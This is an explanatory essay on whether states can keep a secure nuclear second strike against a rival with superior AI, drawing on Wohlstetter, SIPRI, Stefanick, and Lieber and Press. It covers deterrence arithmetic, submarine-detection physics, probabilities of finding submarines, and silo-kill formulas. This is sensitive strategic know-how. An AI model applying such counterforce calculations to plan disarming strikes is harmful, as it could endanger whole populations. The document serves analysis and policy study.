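# Keeping nuclear retaliation secure against a rival with superior AI, and the risk of weapons too costly to defend against

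## What a secure second strike is, and when attack is too costly to defend against

A second strike is nuclear retaliation by a state that has already been hit with nuclear weapons. It is *secure* if no rival could prevent it, even with a surprise attack. Nine states have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, China, France, the United Kingdom, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. All nine are modernising their forces, and perhaps the most important reason is to keep a secure second strike, according to *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter of the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI).

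Advances in AI have revived an old worry about this ability to retaliate. A state with much better AI than its rivals might learn to find their hidden weapons, disrupt the networks that carry their launch orders, or shoot down whatever they fire back. Another worry is that some weapons cost far less to build than to stop. If military competition keeps producing such weapons, states may end up exposed to attacks that no state can afford to defend against. The two worries are connected because a missile that is too expensive to intercept is also well suited to retaliation.

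### Deterrence by retaliation

A state deters an adversary by persuading it not to act, either because the adversary doubts it can get what it wants without unbearable losses or because it expects a punishment worse than the gain. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, scholars at the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, explain deterrence roughly this way in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity. Nuclear deterrence works mainly through the threat of punishment. Winter-Levy and Lalwani add that for as long as it has existed, states have found it hard to impose their will fully on a rival that could retaliate with nuclear weapons.

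A threat to retaliate works only if the weapons would survive the attack. In the 1950s many well-informed people assumed they would, and reasoned that if both sides had the bomb, neither could use it. In *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, a paper for the RAND Corporation, an American defence research institute, Wohlstetter (1958) argued that they had confused the ability to strike first with the ability to strike second. A state that owns weapons can strike first, but to deter an attack it must be able to strike back with whatever the attacker has left it. John F. Loosbrock, who edited a magazine that reprinted the argument from *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (Wohlstetter, 1959), wrote that a state must count on "what we would have left".

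The journalist Richard Rovere imagined the Russians with ten thousand warheads and a missile for each, and the Americans with ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers. He thought a Russian attack would still be folly, because ten hydrogen bombs are enough to ruin a country. Wohlstetter replied that the ten bombs would almost certainly never leave the ground. He put the chance that a given bomber would survive at about one in a million, even if the bombers were at ten separate sites, in shelters that could survive anywhere outside the bomb crater itself.

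A rough reconstruction makes that figure plausible. Ten thousand warheads over ten sites is a thousand per site. If each warhead independently has a probability *p* of destroying its bomber, the bomber survives with probability (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰. This falls to one in a million once *p* reaches about 1.4 per cent, so the attacker could succeed even with very poor missiles.

Vulnerable nuclear weapons also give the other side an incentive to strike first. If two states can each destroy the other's nuclear forces, but only by shooting first, each has reason to fire early even if neither wants a war, because waiting may mean losing the ability to fire at all. Wohlstetter compared this to a gun duel in a Western. Protected forces remove the pressure to fire early and give a government time to check whether an alarm is false.

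Adding weapons can therefore make a state less safe. Wohlstetter's example was the Thor and Jupiter, early American missiles intended for bases in Europe. They would have been close to the Soviet Union and slow to fuel, and, if press reports were right, they would have had no bomb-resistant shelters. Such missiles could do great damage in a surprise attack but would probably not survive one, so a Soviet planner might reasonably see them as preparation for a first strike and be tempted to destroy them early.

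Both sides therefore have to believe that a state could retaliate after a nuclear attack. A state will lean towards firing early if it doubts its own second strike, and its rival may attack if it shares that doubt. *Second-strike assurance* means anything that gives both sides this confidence, such as hidden forces, spare command links or a treaty.

### The forces that states maintain

Most of the larger nuclear powers spread their weapons over land, sea and air, an arrangement known as the triad. On land they keep ballistic missiles in underground silos or on mobile launchers, which are trucks that carry and fire a missile. At sea they have SSBNs, nuclear-powered submarines that carry ballistic missiles. In the air they have bombers or fighter aircraft with nuclear bombs and cruise missiles. These are the estimates of Kristensen and Korda for January 2026:

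| State | Warheads available for use | Of these, deployed | Land-based missile launchers | SSBNs | Nuclear-assigned aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 4,400 | 1,796 | 324 | 13 | 60 |
| United States | 3,700 | 1,770 | 400 | 14 | 65 |
| China | 620 | 34 | 775 | 6 | 20 |
| France | 290 | 280 | none | 4 | 50 |
| United Kingdom | 225 | 120 | none | 4 | none |
| India | 190 | 12 | 88 | 4 | 48 |
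| Pakistan | 170 | none | 126 | none | 36 |

"Deployed" warheads are those on missiles or at bases with operational forces. The last three columns exclude short-range nuclear forces for Russia and the United States. Israel has about 90 warheads and North Korea about 60. The nine stockpiles total about 9,745 warheads, and about 2,442 more are retired and awaiting dismantling. Between 2,100 and 2,200 warheads are on high alert on ballistic missiles, nearly all of them Russian or American.

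In a surprise attack, China's ready force would be much smaller than the 775 launchers in the table suggest. Of those launchers, 300 fire the DF-26, an intermediate-range missile, and SIPRI assigns a nuclear role to only a third of these. Another 320 are new silos, and the US Defense Department assessed in 2025 that China had loaded missiles into more than 100 of its new silos. China also appears to store the great majority of its warheads apart from their missiles.

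Britain is an even clearer example of the gap between the weapons a country owns and those it would have after an attack. It relies on submarines alone, and one is on patrol at any time, with about 40 warheads. A surprise attack that destroyed everything in port and in storage would eliminate the other 185 warheads and leave those 40 as the whole British deterrent. British governments have evidently judged that 40 warheads on a hidden submarine are worth having.

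A country with submarines, missiles and bombers is harder to disarm because an attacker has to solve three different problems at about the same time. Wohlstetter went through the systems of his day and found that each did well against some dangers and badly against others. Submarines were hard to find but also hard to send orders to. Missiles small enough to hide or move had less room for the decoys that help a warhead get past defences. Bombers were easy targets on the ground, but unlike missiles they could take off on an uncertain warning and turn back.

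### Three ways to defeat retaliation

In Luisa Rodriguez's write-up of the interview mentioned above, Winter-Levy and Lalwani name three ways a state could escape retaliation. It could destroy the rival's weapons before they are fired, which would require finding every submarine and mobile launcher. Strategists call an attack on a rival's nuclear weapons and their command system a counterforce strike. If the attack leaves the rival nothing to fire back, they call it a "splendid first strike". The state could also disable the rival's nuclear command and control, which consists of the people, sensors and communication links a government uses to order its weapons to fire or hold fire. Or it could build missile defences good enough to stop what the rival launches.

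Each route attacks a different term in a simple product:

**warheads delivered = arsenal × share surviving × share receiving orders × share penetrating defences**

Take a state with 300 warheads; all the numbers here are invented. A surprise attack destroys 90 per cent of them, so 30 survive. Half of the survivors receive a launch order, which leaves 15. The attacker's defences stop 40 per cent of those, and nine get through:

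300 × 0.10 × 0.50 × 0.60 = 9

Although the attack neutralises 97 per cent of the nuclear warheads (291 of 300), the remaining nine explode on the attacker's cities. Very few governments could have an aim worth that much destruction.

The product also helps explain Wohlstetter's claim that survivability matters more than numbers. Doubling the arsenal has the same effect as doubling the share that survives, but the arsenal can grow only as fast as factories and budgets allow, while the surviving share can collapse. With the same command links and defences, a state with 3,000 warheads would deliver only 4.5 if one in two hundred survived, half as many as the smaller state. Adding warheads at the same exposed bases barely helps, because the blast that destroys one destroys the others too.

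Because the terms multiply, modest successes on several routes can together achieve what a single route cannot. To expect less than one warhead in return by counterforce alone, the attacker in the example would have to destroy 99 per cent of the arsenal, up from 90. With a defence that stops nine warheads in ten, it would need to destroy only about 95 per cent (300 × 0.05 × 0.50 × 0.10 = 0.75). *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, a blog post by pimpale, therefore treats missile defence as a way for an attacker to tolerate an imperfect first strike, since a defence that would be hopeless against a full arsenal may cope with the warheads that survive.

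The formula is a teaching device and simplifies in at least two ways that matter later. First, it treats its terms as independent, which they are not. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, a forum post on AI and nuclear deterrence, points out that an attack on command links need not silence a government permanently. A delay of minutes or hours would give the attacker time to find and destroy weapons that survived the first strike, so a failure of command also lowers the surviving share.

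The formula also gives only an average, which doesn't show how the risk is distributed. "Half receive orders" could mean that every second weapon gets its message, or that the whole command system has an even chance of failing. In the second case, the attacker in the example is equally likely to face no warheads or eighteen. The average is nine in both cases, but a government willing to gamble would judge them very differently from a cautious one.

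Wohlstetter's own list of six hurdles is stricter. A retaliatory force must operate in peacetime at a tolerable cost and without accidents, survive the attack, receive a decision to retaliate, reach enemy territory, get past active defences, and destroy its targets despite shelters or evacuation. "A system must get over all six," he wrote. The first hurdle is easy to overlook. Making each weapon harder to hit leaves less money for more weapons, and a small force suffers disproportionately when it meets the defences. The third hurdle is partly political, because a government that has just lost much of its country must actually decide to fire. The forum post accordingly considers political as well as technical ways to prevent retaliation. A much stronger state might take what it wants in steps, none of them quite worth a nuclear war, or use AI to persuade the other side's leaders to hold back.

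### How much is enough

The claim that nine warheads would deter is plausible, but people have disputed it from the start. Wohlstetter doubted that a few surviving weapons would deter even if they reached their targets. He noted that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing more than 20 million people in the Second World War, and that a modest civil defence programme might keep the damage from ten bombs within limits a ruthless government would accept. By his figures, five half-megaton weapons of the accuracy then expected would kill half the population of an unsheltered city of 900,000. With blast shelters the attacker would need about 60, and with deep rock shelters perhaps over a thousand. A year later, in *Objectives of the United States Military Posture*, Wohlstetter and Rowen (1959) asked whether a guarantee of "only small damage", by which they meant some 10 million Russian dead,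 would be enough to deter.

No formula gives the number of retaliatory warheads needed for deterrence, because it depends on what the attacker stands to lose by not attacking. Wohlstetter describes deterrence as a comparison of risks. A government at peace has little to gain from a first strike and would lose far more if nine of its cities were destroyed in return. A government that expects to lose a war, or believes the other side is about to attack, may decide that waiting is riskier. Nine warheads that are enough in peacetime might therefore fail to deter an attack in a crisis, when one is more likely.

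Deterrence also depends on how much risk the attacker will accept. In the discussion under *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, its writer suggests that a democratic United States would not try to disarm China unless it was almost certain to avoid catastrophic retaliation, while a government with less regard for its civilians would accept worse odds.

Wohlstetter thought the common reassurance that no leader would try a first strike, because none could be sure it would work, was careless. The attacker picks the day, can watch the defender's forces for years beforehand, and knows things about its own missiles that the defender has to guess, so it doesn't share all of the defender's uncertainty. He was right about bombers parked on known airfields. His objection is weaker for a submarine whose position the attacker doesn't know, because then the attacker is uncertain too, and that uncertainty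 deters it. Much of the debate about AI concerns whether better sensors and analysis would remove that uncertainty.

### When attack is the cheaper side

The last term of the product, the share that penetrates defences, depends heavily on money. The usual measure is the *cost-exchange ratio*, the amount the defender must spend to cancel each extra dollar the attacker spends. Attack is cheaper than defence when the ratio is above 1. Suppose that a missile costs $1 million, an interceptor costs $10 million, and every interceptor hits. The ratio is then 10. If the attacker spends another $1 billion on a thousand missiles, the defender must spend $10 billion to be as safe as before. If the interceptors are unreliable and the defender fires two at each missile, the ratio rises to 20.

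Even at a ratio of 10, firing a $10 million interceptor is worthwhile if it saves a city. The ratio matters over time, because the attacker can always answer new defences with more missiles, and the defender falls further behind each round. A defender with more than ten times the attacker's money could still keep up. A state whose AI had made its economy or its weapons factories vastly more productive might be in that position, or might lower the ratio itself.

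Wohlstetter used the idea in 1958 without the name. One way to protect bombers is to scatter them over more bases, so that the enemy needs more missiles to destroy them. A squadron of heavy bombers, with its tankers and equipment, cost perhaps half a billion dollars over five years, while the enemy missile that could destroy it cost perhaps $16 million. The ratio of these costs is about 31 to one in the attacker's favour, and it was still about ten to one or better after he allowed for missiles that fail or miss. He concluded that safety "by brute numbers" was probably neither affordable nor politically feasible.

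In that example, the cheap weapon destroys a second strike. But the same cost advantage of attack over defence protects a second strike when its targets are cities. Wohlstetter remarked that to shield its population from a wave of a thousand nuclear bombers, a state would have the heroic task of shooting down 99 per cent of them, and ten would still arrive. He knew of no way to avoid enormous damage to cities once a surprise attack had begun. An aggressor would have the same difficulty defending its cities against retaliation, provided that enough of the victim's weapons had survived to make up a wave.

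A weapon that nobody can afford to stop secures its owner's ability to retaliate but endangers everyone else. The same missile can be used to retaliate or to strike first. As a means of retaliation, it makes the owner's threat believable even with a small force, which gives rivals less reason to gamble on a first strike. But its owner could also use it first, and it might then destroy the weapons a rival needs to retaliate, or cities in states that have no nuclear weapons. The best case is when weapons are cheap to fire and very hard to find on the ground, because a first strike then gains little and both sides can wait. Even then, populations remain exposed to attack through accident, misjudgement or malice, and the danger grows with each new owner.

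Deterrence also requires an attacker that can be found and has something to lose. It offers little protection against a small group with a cheap but very destructive weapon.

### The question in a time of rapid growth

Lukas Finnveden's *Project Ideas* (Forethought, January 2024) covers only part of this problem. It lists governance problems that might follow if AI made technology advance, say, thirty times faster than now, so that a century of inventions arrived within a few years. Finnveden wanted people to work through concrete scenarios involving technologies such as "Cheap nukes" and small, deadly drones made cheaply and in great numbers. He reasons that growth generally makes effective products cheaper, including destructive ones. He thinks physical defences might contain a pandemic, but he does not know what technology would give a "cheap and convenient defense against a nuclear bomb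 being detonated nearby".

Finnveden's Forethought list covers the cost of defence but not second strikes or nuclear deterrence. He does expect the risks of brinkmanship to rise as new weapons arrive before there are norms for their use, and he cites President Kennedy's estimate that the chance of war in the Cuban missile crisis was "between 1 in 3 and even". He also proposes a norm against any state setting off runaway AI progress on its own, unless perhaps it has prepared to reassure other countries that it will not disempower them. A guaranteed second strike, which he does not consider, is an obvious candidate for such a reassurance.

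*Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence*, recorded in November 2025, argues that if AI could undermine nuclear deterrence, that would be its most significant effect on global security, outweighing any boost to economies or conventional armies.

*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* comes closest to connecting secure second strikes with attacks that are too costly to defend against. It argues that the Cold War arms race stayed survivable partly because it was slow, which gave rivals time to invest in their "second strike assurances" after each new weapon. If the United States had had a fully developed intercontinental missile in the mid-1950s, when the Soviet Union still relied on bombers and had no nuclear submarine in service, both sides would have been severely tempted to strike first. AI-driven research could compress decades of such change into too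 short a time for a rival to respond.

The post then connects the two problems by suggesting that a state that was losing its ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons would not necessarily submit. If it were desperate enough, it could turn to threats that missile defence cannot stop, such as an engineered pathogen or an enormous bomb set off on its own soil to spread fallout. This is a conjecture about how frightened governments behave, since the writer calls the post a set of quick thoughts and gives no probability. If it is right, a state that uses its AI lead to take away a rival's second strike may give that rival its strongest reason to build weapons that nobody can defend against.

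## Missile submarines and the search for them

The security of a state's second strike depends primarily on its ballistic missile submarines. In a surprise attack on a country at peace, the submarines at sea may carry the only nuclear weapons whose position the attacker doesn't know. Silos and airfields are fixed, and Pimpale points out that Russia and China normally keep their mobile launchers in garrison. An attacker that could find a handful of submarines would remove the biggest obstacle to disarming its rival.

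Experts disagree about how long submarines can stay hidden. *Undersea nuclear forces* (Stefanick, 2025) concludes that American, Russian and Chinese SSBNs will likely remain reliable for retaliation over the next 20 years and beyond. But the subtitle of *Transparent Oceans?* (2020), an Australian National University study, warns that the task of countering detection "may be insuperable". *The Standstill Conundrum* (2021) also warns that submarines may become vulnerable to detection.

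### Why the sea hides them

An SSBN is about 170 metres long and 13 metres wide, but it is hard to find because seawater blocks radio waves, which makes radar nearly useless against a submerged hull. Sound travels much further, especially at low frequencies, so navies put most of their effort into making submarines quiet. Engineers isolate the machinery from the hull, redesign the propeller and coat the outside with material that absorbs sonar pulses. In 2009 two SSBNs, the British HMS Vanguard and the French Le Triomphant, collided in the Atlantic. Stefanick cites the accident as a sign of how hard it is for one submarine to detect another.

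The sea itself is noisy. Shipping has recently been raising the noise in the Barents Sea, where Russian ballistic missile submarines patrol, by about ten decibels a decade, which is a tenfold increase in power. In the deep South China Sea, the background noise can vary by a factor of 100 between winter and summer.

The difficulty of the search also depends on the size of the patrol area. American SSBNs can use tens of millions of square kilometres of open ocean. Russian and Chinese SSBNs stay closer to home, and Stefanick puts each country's patrol waters at very roughly 3 million square kilometres.

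Even a very good sensor can produce many false alarms when it searches a large area. Each time it samples a patch of sea, software must decide whether the data contain a submarine or only noise. A stricter setting reduces false alarms but misses more real submarines. If the software makes a million decisions an hour and mistakes noise for a submarine once in 100,000, it reports ten false submarines an hour, or 240 a day, in waters that hold perhaps five real ones. The searcher then has to link successive reports into tracks, and false reports can also form convincing tracks. Stefanick cites theoretical work which found that, above a certain density of false alarms, a tracking algorithm can lose its targets even with unlimited computing power.

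### Sonar, and the years when it worked

Passive sonar only listens, so it doesn't give the searcher away. Its range depends heavily on the submarine's speed. Stefanick reports a Chinese study of American equipment in the Miyako Strait, which is about 250 kilometres wide and is one of the exits from China's coastal seas to the Pacific. The study estimated that a large seabed array would detect a slow submarine at 5 to 63 kilometres, and an array towed behind a ship at only 1 to 6. Active sonar sends out a pulse and listens for the echo, which works even against a silent submarine. But the submarine can hear the pulse from much further away than the searcher can hear the echo, so it often has time to leave.

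Between the 1960s and the 1980s these methods worked well enough for the United States to follow many Soviet submarines. Early Soviet missiles had short ranges, so the submarines had to pass between Greenland, Iceland and Britain to get within reach of America. The US Navy had laid hydrophones there. Deep water contains a layer that traps sound and carries it for hundreds of kilometres, and Soviet submarines were noisy. The hydrophones gave a rough position, and aircraft and attack submarines narrowed it down. American attack submarines were quiet enough to trail a Soviet boat undetected. Admiral David Jeremiah, a former commander of the Pacific Fleet, recalled that "we could do a body count and know exactly where they were".

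Longer-range missiles then allowed Soviet SSBNs to stay in *bastions*, home waters that the Soviet navy could defend. This made them harder to track, but according to pimpale the Americans still managed it through much of the 1980s by using towed arrays and tapping Soviet undersea cables. Quieter submarines probably did more to hinder tracking in the long run. Russia's newest SSBNs may be approaching American levels of quietness, and Stefanick thinks the United States is very unlikely to regain its old advantage. The United States also has fewer attack submarines to search with, 50 in 2022 against 96 in 1985. James Fanell, a retired naval intelligence officer, told Congress in 2018 that the United States could not count on finding even Chinese SSBNs once a crisis had begun, although analysts generally consider them noisier than Russian ones. The US Navy keeps its current capabilities secret,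 so outsiders can only infer how well it can still track SSBNs.

During the Cold War, Soviet missile submarines (SSBNs) were exposed for years, while American ones had direct access to the open ocean. Cote (2019) therefore warns against generalising about SSBNs, whose survivability depends on which country owns them, who is looking for them, and what technology each side has.

### Magnetic sensors, radar and lasers

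A steel hull slightly distorts the Earth's magnetic field, and an instrument can detect this from about a kilometre away. The distortion fades with the cube of distance, so doubling the range takes an instrument eight times as sensitive. Some people claim a range of 6 kilometres for new quantum magnetometers, which would take 216 times the sensitivity needed for 1 kilometre. Even that range would cover only a tiny part of an ocean. Stefanick adds that very sensitive instruments are easy to fool with decoys that imitate a submarine's magnetic signature. The electric field around a hull is even less useful for detection, because it disappears into the background within tens of metres.

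Radar satellites can search far more widely, by day or night and through cloud. They cannot detect the submarine itself, but they might detect its effect on the surface. A moving hull leaves turbulence and underwater waves, and some of this may spread upwards and change the ripples that reflect radar. The United States and the Soviet Union both worked hard on the idea. In a Chinese simulation that Stefanick quotes, the chance of detection fell dramatically when the submarine was slow or deep, or when the wind was high. SSBNs on patrol are slow and deep, and Stefanick found no evidence that a satellite can reliably track them.

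pimpale considers wakes a more promising signal in the shallow bastions. Stefanick agrees that shallow water helps radar, but he expects the defender to benefit more. An attack submarine that enters a bastion has to stay near the surface and may have to hurry, and the defender can fly radar drones over its own waters.

Lidar fires laser pulses into the sea and times the reflections. According to pimpale, it can detect submarines within 200 metres of the surface, and China is developing a system that would reach 500 metres. The depth light can reach depends heavily on how clear the water is. The rough estimates below assume a one-joule pulse of blue-green light, which contains about 2.5 × 10¹⁸ photons, and a satellite 500 kilometres up with a one-square-metre telescope. In the clearest ocean water, light loses about 2 per cent of its strength per metre. A pulse sent 200 metres down and back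 keeps 0.98⁴⁰⁰ of its light, or about one part in 3,000, and the telescope would catch at most about a thousand photons. In murky coastal water, where light loses 10 per cent per metre, the telescope would catch on average about two thousandths of a photon per pulse from a submarine at 100 metres.

These are upper limits, because they assume that the whole pulse hits a white hull, and they ignore the light that the water scatters back. Pimpale's figure of 200 metres is therefore conceivable in the clearest open ocean but not in murky coastal water.

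Searching a large area with satellite lasers would also be difficult. Based on a published simulation, Stefanick assumes that each pulse would need at least about one joule, and he estimates that a satellite would have to fire some 2,000 pulses a second to hit a submarine three times on each pass. Even if scan lines 100 metres apart were enough, one such laser would cover only 0.7 square kilometres a second. It would need about 50 days directly above a bastion to scan it once, and scanning it every hour would require about 1,200 lasers overhead at once.

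Clouds also block lidar, and they cover between 50 and nearly 80 per cent of the sky over the Taiwan Strait. Pimpale replies that an attacker can wait for good weather. Suppose five submarines are far enough apart to have independent weather. With 50 per cent cloud, all five are under clear sky on one day in 32, so the attacker waits about a month. With 80 per cent cloud, this happens on one day in 3,125, so the wait is more than eight years.

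Pimpale's wildcard is neutrino detection. Reactors emit vast numbers of neutrinos, and no hull can block them, but they pass through detectors almost as easily. One large detector in Japan uses about 50,000 tons of water. Pimpale is encouraged by a recent experiment that detected reactor neutrinos with a target of only 3 kilograms. But the flux falls with the square of distance, so a detector 100 kilometres from a reactor receives a millionth of the signal it would receive at 100 metres. Pimpale admits that the quantum effects that might make up for this loss are speculative.

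### Drones that follow a submarine

A navy could avoid much of the searching if underwater drones followed each SSBN from port. The drones' main weakness is limited energy. In a Chinese study, a large drone with an improved power system had a range of about 2,780 kilometres at 9.3 kilometres an hour, or 12 to 13 days of travel. Submarines can stay submerged for months, so one drone would have to hand over to the next at a place nobody would know in advance.

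Stefanick estimates that such a relay would need about 100,000 drones waiting at any time to cover 10 million square kilometres of ocean, with many more in transit or under repair. He assumes one drone every 10 kilometres, and that drones can signal to each other over that distance. This is generous, because a signal that loud might alert the submarine. With a range of 20 kilometres, the number waiting would fall to 25,000, and with a range of 5 it would rise to 400,000. A Russian or Chinese bastion would need only about 30,000 at 10-kilometre spacing, but the defender would be hunting the drones there.

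Small reactors would solve the drones' energy problem. pimpale thinks the reactors might take only a year or more to develop and expects AI to let the drones operate on their own. Stefanick answers that a reactor-powered drone would also have to be as quiet as a modern submarine, and would end up costing nearly as much as one.

### What AI would add

No single sensor is good enough, so the argument that AI could help find submarines depends on combining them. As Winter-Levy described the idea to 80,000 Hours, machine learning would sift faint signals from thousands of sonars, magnetic detectors and radar satellites, and add intercepted messages and reports from spies. Combining sensors does reduce false alarms. If two sensors each give a false alarm once in a thousand samples, and their errors are unrelated, both will give one for the same patch of sea only once in a million.

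But a decoy that fools both sensors removes that benefit, and no algorithm can recover a signal that never reached a sensor. Stefanick notes that the neural-network detectors in published work still do worse as the signal gets weaker relative to the noise. He expects defenders to gain somewhat more from AI, because fixed sensors in home waters can collect years of data on what those waters normally sound like. AI could also generate false submarine noises, though he regards this as a modest improvement on playing a recording.

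### Finding all of them at once

An attacker has to find every submarine, or nearly every one, because a single SSBN can carry enough warheads to destroy many cities. Stefanick gives the example of ten American attack submarines hunting five SSBNs in a bastion. The bastion has five patrol zones of 600,000 square kilometres each, and two attack submarines search each zone. Each submarine moves at 10 kilometres an hour and detects everything within 10 kilometres on either side, so a pair covers 400 square kilometres an hour and sweeps its zone in about 63 days.

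That would be enough if the SSBN stayed still, but a moving one can enter water that the hunters have already searched. The chance that they have found it after *t* days is about 1 − e^(−*t*/63), which reaches 95 per cent after about 180 days. The chance that they have found all five by then is 0.95⁵, or 77 per cent. After 60 days it is only about 10 per cent.

To be 99 per cent sure of finding all five submarines, the attacker needs a 0.998 probability of finding each one, because 0.998⁵ is about 0.99. By the same formula, that would take around 390 days. Even this estimate is optimistic for the attacker, because it assumes that the searchers know the boundaries of each zone, have no false alarms and face no interference. The attacker would also have to keep tracking each submarine it finds until it has found the fifth, since it needs all five positions at the same moment.

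The table extends the calculation to other numbers of submarines.

| Submarines at sea | Chance of finding all, at 50% each | Chance of finding all, at 95% each | Chance needed for each, to be 99% sure of all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 95% | 0.990 |
| 2 | 25% | 90% | 0.995 |
| 5 | 3% | 77% | 0.998 |
| 10 | 0.1% | 60% | 0.999 |

All these figures assume that each search succeeds or fails independently. That is reasonable for ten hunters in five zones, but not for a new technology that works against a whole class of submarine. Suppose a new satellite sensor has a 95 per cent chance of revealing every SSBN in the fleet and a 5 per cent chance of revealing none. Each submarine still has a 95 per cent chance of being found, but the chance of finding all five is now also 95 per cent, and it would be the same for fifty. Extra submarines therefore help a state survive the chance loss of individual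 boats, but not a weakness that all of them share.

The attacker could also reduce its doubts beforehand, for example by testing the sensor on its own submarines. The remaining doubt would still be frightening, because if the sensor failed it would miss the whole fleet. Lalwani asked on 80,000 Hours whether a president would believe an AI system that reported with certainty where all of China's nuclear weapons were. A president would have good reason to hesitate if the sensor had never been used in war.

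### What it costs to stay hidden

Decoys are probably the cheapest protection. A simple one plays a recording of a submarine through an underwater loudspeaker. Shallow water makes the recording harder to detect as a fake, because sound that has travelled far through it loses the high frequencies that would expose the difference. Russia is developing a more elaborate decoy, a large drone called Surrogat with an advertised range of 1,400 kilometres.

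Jamming can also be cheap. A lidar return from deep water is so faint that a fairly weak light at the surface, pointed at the satellite, could mask it. Deceiving a radar satellite is harder because the jammer needs to know exactly where the satellite is.

Quieting costs much more, because large improvements tend to arrive with new submarines. The US Navy ranks its next class of SSBN above every other shipbuilding programme. A submarine that is already quieter than the surrounding sea also gains little from further quieting. Staying deep and slow adds no construction cost, but it makes a submarine harder to command. The radio signals that carry launch orders penetrate only tens of metres of seawater, according to pimpale.

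The main drawback of a bastion is that the ships, aircraft and attack submarines guarding it cannot fight elsewhere. The enemy also knows roughly where to look. Seabed sensors could take over some of the guarding. In 2017 Chinese state media reported a plan to spend more than 2 billion renminbi, about $300 million, over five years on an underwater surveillance network in the South and East China Seas.

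A hunter that spends months in a bastion is likely to pass one of these sensors, so the defender may detect it before it finds an SSBN. If hunters take 60 days on average to find an SSBN, and the sensors take 20 days on average to detect a hunter, the defender detects the hunter first with probability (1/20) ÷ (1/20 + 1/60), or three times in four. More sensors improve the odds further. An SSBN that has already been found can still expose the hunter by leading it past friendly sensors, which Cold War analysts called "delousing".

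### How far the 20-year forecast reaches

Stefanick expects measures like these to improve faster, and at lower cost, than the means of defeating them. For his forecast to hold, SSBNs must get safely from port to deep water, which he takes for granted, and Russia and China must keep control of the air and the sea surface over their bastions. Above all, sensor technology must advance at roughly the same pace on both sides, and any surveillance system big enough to watch an ocean must be visible early enough for the other side to respond.

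Pimpale argues that a large AI lead could overturn the assumption of equal progress. Much of the work in detecting submarines is software, such as signal processing and drone control, and AI may speed up software more than anything else. Pimpale estimates that a state far enough ahead could build a useful surveillance system in two to four years, while a new submarine would take five to seven even with advanced AI doing most of the design. The leading state might also hide its sensors in commercial satellites.

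Mass-produced drones could shorten the search in Stefanick's example. If a thousand drones replaced his ten attack submarines, travelling at the same speed but detecting things at only a quarter of the distance, they would sweep each zone in two and a half days. After about 16 days, there would be a 99 per cent chance that they had found all five SSBNs. The drones would still have to survive in defended waters, ignore the decoys and run for longer than present designs can. But the search takes 180 days in his example because the United States has so few attack submarines, and a state with automated factories might not face that limit.

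Pimpale's timetable also has a weakness, because the defender can change patrol routes and put out decoys and jammers much sooner than it could redesign its submarines. The period of vulnerability is therefore shorter than the dates suggest, provided the defender knows it is being watched. Pimpale does not call transparent oceans inevitable, and says the biggest uncertainty is manufacturing sensor constellations at scale.

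Stefanick's forecast therefore looks sound for rivals whose AI is roughly equal. It is much less informative about a state that falls several years behind, because he treats AI as a tool that both sides will have. *The Future of Submarine Second Strike and the Balance of Stability*, from the American think tank CSIS, predicts that advances in detection will at first favour the states with the best computing and robotics, then spread among the major powers. That temporary lead might be enough for an attacker.

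### One submarine or many

The United States is in the best position. If ten hunters searched for its SSBNs under the same conditions as in Stefanick's example, but across ten times the area, they would need about five years to reach a 95 per cent chance of finding each one. He assumes that in a conflict Russia and China would each have about five SSBNs at sea, in smaller waters that they can defend.

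Britain, with one submarine on patrol, has much less margin. An attacker needs to find only that boat and can concentrate all its hunters on it, starting at the port. Accidents also matter more. If the 2009 collision had been worse, Britain might have had no SSBN on patrol until another could sail.

A second British submarine at sea would help against ordinary searches but not against a breakthrough that exposed the whole class, and Britain has no other nuclear forces to fall back on. Its alliances, including NATO, may matter more, because an attacker that expected the United States or France to retaliate on Britain's behalf would have to find their submarines too.

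## Silos, mobile launchers and the decoys that protect them

Unlike a submarine, which must stay hidden to survive, a missile on land can survive in a known location if it is surrounded by enough concrete and steel. A silo's hardness is the blast pressure it can withstand, measured in pounds per square inch (psi). In a Cold War example from *US Counterforce Nuclear Weapon Capabilities* (Leitenberg, 2026), an American missile of moderate accuracy and explosive power could seriously threaten a Soviet silo built to withstand 300 psi, but hardening the same silo to 2,000 psi probably removed the threat.

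Hardening no longer protects silos as well as it once did. Lieber and Press (2017), two American political scientists, argue that better missile guidance has largely negated hardening and that better sensors are now making concealment less effective. Their evidence is much stronger for guidance than for sensors.

### How accuracy overtook concrete

The chance that a warhead destroys a silo depends on two distances. The lethal radius is how close the warhead must explode to destroy the silo. The median miss distance is the distance from the aim point within which half of all warheads land. The textbook formula is:

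**chance of destruction = 1 − 0.5^((lethal radius ÷ median miss distance)²)**

If the two distances are equal, the chance is 50 per cent. If engineers then halve the miss distance, the ratio becomes 2, its square is 4, and the chance rises to 1 − 1/16, or 94 per cent.

A bigger bomb is a poor substitute for accuracy, because the lethal radius grows only with the cube root of the explosive power, so doubling the radius takes a bomb eight times as powerful. Press, in *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, estimates that American missiles have halved their miss distance twice since 1985, so that a warhead with 1/64 of the old power would now do the same job. The fraction would be about 1/28 based on his own figures of 183 metres then and an effective 60 metres now, which is still a large reduction.

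Lieber and Press estimate that in 1985 a warhead from an American land-based missile had a 54 per cent chance of destroying a silo hardened to 3,000 psi. By 2017 the same type of warhead had a 74 per cent chance. The formula reproduces this increase. If one missile in five malfunctions, the traditional assumption, a 54 per cent chance implies a lethal radius of about 233 metres. New guidance cut the median miss distance from 183 to 120 metres, which gives a missile that works a 93 per cent chance of destroying the silo. Allowing for malfunctions reduces that to 74 per cent.

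Submarine missiles improved far more, from 9 per cent to 80 per cent with the larger of their two warheads. *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, Lieber and Press's summary for the Belfer Center, gives the later figure as about 90 per cent, probably because it assumes only one missile in ten malfunctions. A newer fuse also corrects for warheads flying slightly long or short. They estimate that it roughly tripled the American submarine arsenal's effectiveness against hard targets.

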